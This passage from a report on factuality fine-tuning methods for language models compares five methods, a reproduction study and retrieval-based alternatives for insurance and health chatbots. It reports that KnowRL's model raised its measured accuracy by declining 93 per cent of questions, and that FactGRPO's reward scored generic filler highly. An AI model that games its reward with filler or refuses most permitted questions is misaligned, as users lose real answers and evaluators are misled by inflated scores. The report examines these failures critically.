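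| KnowRL, released model | Share of attempted answers that were right | +2.6 | +3.7 |
| FactGRPO | Precision of biographies | +21.2 | +1.1 |
| FAITH, reinforcement learning only | Accuracy on questions the model appears to know | +1.2 | +0.3 |

In an independent test, FLAME's improvement in factuality partly held up, but its developers' claim that it doesn't reduce helpfulness did not. The researchers who ran the test had to replace reward models that the developers never released and a judge model that OpenAI had retired, so it is unclear whether the method or these substitutions caused the difference.

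The reproduction retrained FactAlign without the general preference data that the original had mixed in, and the model did not improve. The developers' own version without that data did not improve either. Their released Llama 3 8B model did much better in the reproduction and was the study's clearest success. It made 12.0 unsupported claims per answer, down from 14.7 before the training, and slightly more supported claims, in answers of about the same length.

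KnowRL shows that a gain can be reproduced and still be misleading. The released model's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 2.0 to 5.7 per cent, as the developers had reported. But the share of questions it declined rose from 10 to 93 per cent, and its correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500.

The FactGRPO run used about a tenth of the original training, so it is weak evidence of what the full method can do. FAITH never declined a question on three of its four datasets and almost never did on the fourth, although between 17 and 56 per cent of the questions were labelled as unknown to the model under its own scheme.

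### Five methods on one model

For the shared comparison, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, 817 from TruthfulQA (which targets common misconceptions), 495 requests for biographies and 253 other requests for factual information. GPT-4o graded the short answers, and VeriScore checked the claims in the long ones. All figures are percentages except the number of supported claims.

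| Training | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: wrong | TruthfulQA: right | Supported claims per biography | Precision, biographies | Precision, other requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Meta's own | 3.4 | 15.4 | 41.6 | 12.0 | 35.1 | 61.8 |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 11.7 | 42.4 | 10.6 | 33.8 | 62.1 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 15.5 | 43.5 | 11.7 | 34.3 | 59.8 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 14.6 | 40.3 | 11.3 | 28.1 | 58.2 |
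| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 10.1 | 34.2 | 62.4 |
| FAITH | 4.9 | 95.1 | 17.0 | 0.4 | 37.4 | 10.1 |

No increase in right answers or precision in this table is statistically significant. Some of the losses are significant, including KnowRL's on biographies and the large drops on TruthfulQA.

Accuracy doesn't distinguish wrong answers from declined ones, but the rate of wrong answers can be calculated from the published rates of right and declined answers. FactGRPO's model got slightly more SimpleQA questions right than the untrained model, but it got more than three times as many wrong because it stopped declining them. FLAME had a smaller, opposite effect, with 37 fewer wrong answers per 1,000 questions and two fewer right ones. That trade would be worthwhile for a health chatbot if it held up in a larger test.

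Two significant gains appeared when the researchers counted only claims relevant to the question. FAITH's precision on biographies was 37.2 per cent by this stricter measure, compared with 28.3 per cent for the untrained model, but its answers were typically a few words long and contained less than one claim on average. FactGRPO's F1@20 on biographies rose by 0.017, a small fraction of the published improvement. K is the median number of claims across the pool of models. Adding FactGRPO's second run to the pool would raise K from 20 to 23, and at 23 the gain is no longer significant.

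### What the models learned instead

The average length of FAITH's biographies fell from 274 words to three during supervised fine-tuning, because the example answers were short replies to quiz-style questions. The reward used in the reinforcement learning that followed did nothing to reverse this.

KnowRL's reward also assumes short questions with a known answer. On requests for long answers, most of its terms give no useful signal, and after training the model wrote more claims, with lower precision.

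FactGRPO rewards filler claims. In one case the model said that it had no information about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, and then described what garden designers do. The response scored 0.93 out of 1 for supported claims, while the relevance part of the reward could not exceed 0.1 in this set-up. An insurer's chatbot trained this way could get a high reward for explaining how burst pipes happen when it couldn't find the customer's cover.

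It is less clear that the training made the model write more filler. Filler claims appeared in 36 per cent of FactGRPO's biographies, at the low end of the range for methods that produced long answers. The reward doesn't discourage the filler these models already write, and a longer run might increase it.

Amatya and colleagues also scored every model's answers with every method's reward. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers higher than those of the model trained with FLAME. Offline preference training and reinforcement learning performed about equally. Once supervised fine-tuning had set the length and format of the answers, either method changed accuracy on short questions by less than one point, and precision and F1@K on long answers by less than three.

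### The measurements moved more than the models

For the models that answered at length, counting only relevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on the other requests. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points. The articles supported two fifths of the claims that web pages supported.

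Whether FactGRPO appeared to improve on the untrained model also depended on the evidence used to check the answers. Its precision was slightly lower than the untrained model's when the answers were checked against web search results, but significantly higher when the same answers were checked against Wikipedia.

Other evaluation choices also affected the scores. Setting K to 5 instead of 29 raised the untrained model's F1 on biographies from 0.33 to 0.44. Using a second judge changed up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA, though FactGRPO and FAITH still showed big losses. When the researchers ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted an identical list of claims less than half the time.

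To see which verdicts were right, two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed on whether a claim was supported for 78 per cent of the claims they both judged. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97 per cent of the claims it accepted but only 65 per cent of those it rejected, so its precision figures are probably too low. The relevance filter also wrongly rejected many claims. While 99 per cent of the claims it kept were relevant, only 55 per cent of those it removed were irrelevant. The drops of 4 to 15 points are best read as upper limits.

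### What the reproduction means for insurance and health

The study gives good reason to be cautious about published gains, but it is weaker evidence of how well each method can work. In the shared comparison, the researchers trained adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, and left the rest of the model unchanged. Training was often shorter than in the original work, and they trained each method only once, so they can't say how much results would vary between runs. They also included answers by Llama 2 70B in FLAME's supervised examples, although using the model's own answers is one of FLAME's main features.

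No test set came from insurance or health, and the five methods mainly train a model to answer from memory. A model that can't remember who Diego Suarez is may still learn to notice that a policy doesn't mention the cost of finding leaks, since that only requires comparing the question with the policy. The negative results therefore don't show that training on supplied documents fails.

These problems mean that the domain results, most of which come from the developers, need stronger evidence. The low hallucination rates that *Baichuan-M3* and Zhu and colleagues report are the most likely to be affected, because training and testing used much the same checker. The findings that physicians or other trained readers checked, such as those on the cleaned patient summaries and MedAgent-R1's citations, are more convincing, but those studies are small and no one seems to have reproduced them independently.

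### Training on one topic and testing on another

A home insurer that trains its chatbot on questions about burst pipes will also want better answers about theft. In *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024, presented at a conference in 2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested whether gains in factuality carry over to new kinds of question. They trained two Llama models on about 2,700 preference pairs built from biographies of famous people, using five preference methods, including DPO. They then tested the models on biographies and on three kinds of question that were not in the training data.

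The table shows results for Llama 3 8B with DPO and CPO, a variant of DPO that needs less memory. The first two columns give precision and the next two give accuracy, all in per cent.

| Training | Biographies | Open questions | Questions with a false premise | Short factual questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Meta's own | 86.4 | 69.1 | 82.9 | 74.3 | 78.2 |
| DPO | 91.9 | 72.3 | 56.0 | 70.2 | 72.6 |
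| DPO with atomic pairs | 90.7 | 69.5 | 67.3 | 77.3 | 76.2 |
| CPO | 91.3 | 71.4 | 59.9 | 67.2 | 72.5 |
| CPO with atomic pairs | 90.2 | 69.6 | 92.4 | 75.4 | 81.9 |

DPO improved the biographies but made the model much worse at spotting false premises, such as a question about why someone won a prize they never received. An insurance chatbot with this fault might explain how to claim under a clause 7.3 that doesn't exist. All five methods lowered Llama 3's average score.

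Llama 2 7B's average, by contrast, rose with every method, partly because the model had been so poor at questions with a false premise that it had plenty of room to improve. Transfer therefore depends heavily on the starting model.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training was too shallow. After DPO on biographies, Llama 2's most likely next word changed about three times as often in biographies as in answers to open questions. This may explain why answers to open questions improved so little, but not why Llama 3 got so much worse at handling false premises, since its behaviour there clearly changed.

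Their remedy, called APEFT, adds pairs about single facts. A program splits the training biographies into claims and asks the model many times whether each one is true. If the model answers correctly only some of the time, a correct reply and a wrong one become a new pair. The researchers added 2,063 of these "atomic" pairs to the original ones.

APEFT is a promising fix for part of the problem. Adding its atomic pairs raised Llama 3's average with all five methods, though DPO and one other method still left it below the model before fine-tuning. Most of the recovery came from false-premise questions and short factual questions. Llama 3's precision on open questions fell with all five methods, while Llama 2's rose with all five. The atomic pairs train a model to judge whether a statement is true, which is closer to spotting a false premise than to writing a long answer.

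*FactAlign* found better transfer. Its developers trained Gemma 2B on 19 topics and tested it on another 19. Adding the factuality data to general preference training raised F1@100 by 7.0 points on the training topics and 4.0 on the new ones. Some of this may again reflect longer answers, since that habit carries over easily to new topics. In Dong and colleagues' tests, FAITH beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning by 12.8 points on the three datasets used in training but by only 1.5 on a fourth.

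More data won't necessarily help. Llama 2's accuracy on short factual questions fell sharply as Yuan and colleagues added more biography pairs. An insurer should keep at least one whole product out of the training data and test the model on that product.

### Using a stronger model, with or without search

An insurer or hospital may get a bigger improvement by switching models than by fine-tuning. *FactAlign* raised Llama 3 8B's FActScore from 55.0 to 62.8 in 2024, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 84.0 with no extra training. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.8, which contradicts the paper's claim that its trained models beat GPT-3.5 on this measure. The trained models did beat it on F1@100, mainly because GPT-3.5 wrote much shorter answers.

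Leading general models still make many claims that their sources don't support. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and coding, and on follow-up questions from another model. Except in coding, the models had to cite a source for each factual claim. A judge model then looked up the source, reading the full text where needed, and rejected the claim if the source didn't exist or didn't support it.

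Claude Opus 4.5 failed on about 60 per cent of claims without web search. With search, it and GPT-5.2 each failed on about 30 per cent. These are averages across the four fields, not error rates for medicine alone, and newer models have since replaced both. The test is meant to be hard. It is weighted towards obscure facts, and a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a failure.

Search halved Opus 4.5's failure rate. This was a far larger effect than any of the five training methods had on Llama 3.1, although the tests are too different to compare directly. In the remaining failures, the model often cited a real and relevant source for a claim that wasn't in it. Training a model to keep to its documents is meant to prevent this kind of error, so it is better seen as an addition to retrieval than as an alternative.

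Fan and colleagues also found that hallucinations became more common in later replies, as models built on their earlier mistakes. A customer told about the invented £5,000 limit may next ask how to claim it, and the chatbot may then invent a procedure. Most training and testing for factuality, however, uses single questions.

In insurance, the most recent comparison of general models is *InsClaimBench*. The best of the six models tested made the right payment decision in about 80 per cent of cases. All six did worst on medical expense claims, where they got 65 to 74 per cent of decisions right. They also had particular trouble working out what had happened and what had caused the loss, which they got right in 70 to 76 per cent of cases.

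The small open model in that test, Qwen3.5-27B, was only about six points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on whether to pay. But when its answer was to pay, the amount was wrong by an average of 29 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fine-tuning might narrow that gap, but an ordinary program that applies the policy's formula would probably calculate the payment more cheaply and safely.

### Examples in the prompt and checks after the answer

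Some developers avoid changing the model. Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Med-HEAL*, argue that knowledge added by fine-tuning goes out of date when guidelines change, and that repeated training can damage the model's other abilities. They tried to improve answers about patients' discharge summaries by changing only what happens when the model is used.

The researchers collected 348 wrong answers from BioMistral 7B, a model fine-tuned on medical papers. For each new question, a program found an earlier question with a similar discharge summary and put it in the prompt with a good answer, a corrected mistake or both. These examples alone made little difference and sometimes lowered accuracy. Asking models to reason step by step helped some but not others.

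A version with self-checking worked better. The model answers the question, then looks for the most serious error in its own answer. If it finds one, it writes a new answer with the criticism and a worked example in the prompt. It then compares the two and keeps the original if the new one seems worse. The table gives the percentage of 962 questions answered correctly.

| Model | Direct answer | With self-checking | Statistically significant |
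|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 48.1 | 50.4 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 76.9 | 85.9 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.1 | 94.1 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.6 | 92.8 | Yes |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.3 | 98.0 | No |

The gains are probably somewhat inflated. GPT-4o graded the answers, and Liao and colleagues adjusted its grades for the errors it made on 100 answers checked by medical students. The adjustment makes every difference a quarter larger, and it estimates how often GPT-4o accepts a wrong answer from only 13 wrong answers. The paper also reports each model's best result with the method. The test compares each answer with a reference, so it can miss an unsupported detail in an otherwise correct answer.

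Still, two or three extra calls per answer improved some models' results without any training. BioMistral had the most room to improve, but it couldn't follow the instruction to criticise its own output and often produced unrelated medical text instead. Its context window also held only about 4,000 tokens, and long discharge notes used up most of that. Its specialised training had not made up for these weaknesses.

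Self-checking depends on the model recognising its own mistakes. A separate check against documents can catch errors that the model would repeat, but it can also spoil correct answers. When FAITH's correcting model changed whether an answer was right on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it fixed the answer 87 per cent of the time. On science questions it spoiled more answers than it fixed, and with the Mistral model it lowered accuracy from 83.7 to 81.4 per cent.

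Deleting every claim that fails a check is even riskier. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, about a third of the claims that VeriScore rejected were supported, counting only claims on which the two annotators agreed. A checker that has the customer's policy should do better than one that depends on web search, but an insurer would need to measure its errors before letting it delete any mention of an exclusion from an answer.

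### When training a smaller model still makes sense

Privacy is probably the strongest reason to use a small local model. A hospital may not be allowed to send patient records to an outside company, or may not want to. Liao and colleagues ran all their local models on one workstation with a single consumer graphics card, so most hospitals could run a small model.

The reproduction's results also suggest trying several existing models before fine-tuning one. Qwen3 8B scored 96.3 per cent with no extra training, twice the score of BioMistral, which is about the same size. No method in the reproduction made nearly as much difference. A developer who spends months fine-tuning an older model may still get worse results than a newer, free model gives without fine-tuning.

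A small model can be cheaper when an organisation answers very large numbers of similar questions. The computing for training need not be expensive. Amatya and colleagues used about 140 hours of graphics-processor time to train all five methods they compared. Expert time often costs more, especially when specialists have to check the training examples by hand. The developer must also pay for new tests whenever the model or the task changes. Unless the volume is high, these costs can easily exceed the savings.

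Training is more likely to help when the set of documents is fixed and the task is narrow, as it was for the small models that explained Formula 1 strategy. An insurer that trains a small model to write standard letters should still include the current policy in the model's input, so that a new edition of the policy doesn't require retraining. For broader insurance work, Zhou and colleagues conclude from their mostly exam-style test that general models fine-tuned on insurance data adapt better than those that weren't. They also found that current models have weaknesses in actuarial work, compliance and decisions about claims.

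Before choosing the fine-tuned model, the insurer should compare it with the original model and with a strong general model. It should give all three the same policy wording and questions, including some about a product left out of the fine-tuning, and check the claims in their answers the same way. If privacy concerns rule out using the general model with real customers, the insurer can still run this comparison with invented customer details.
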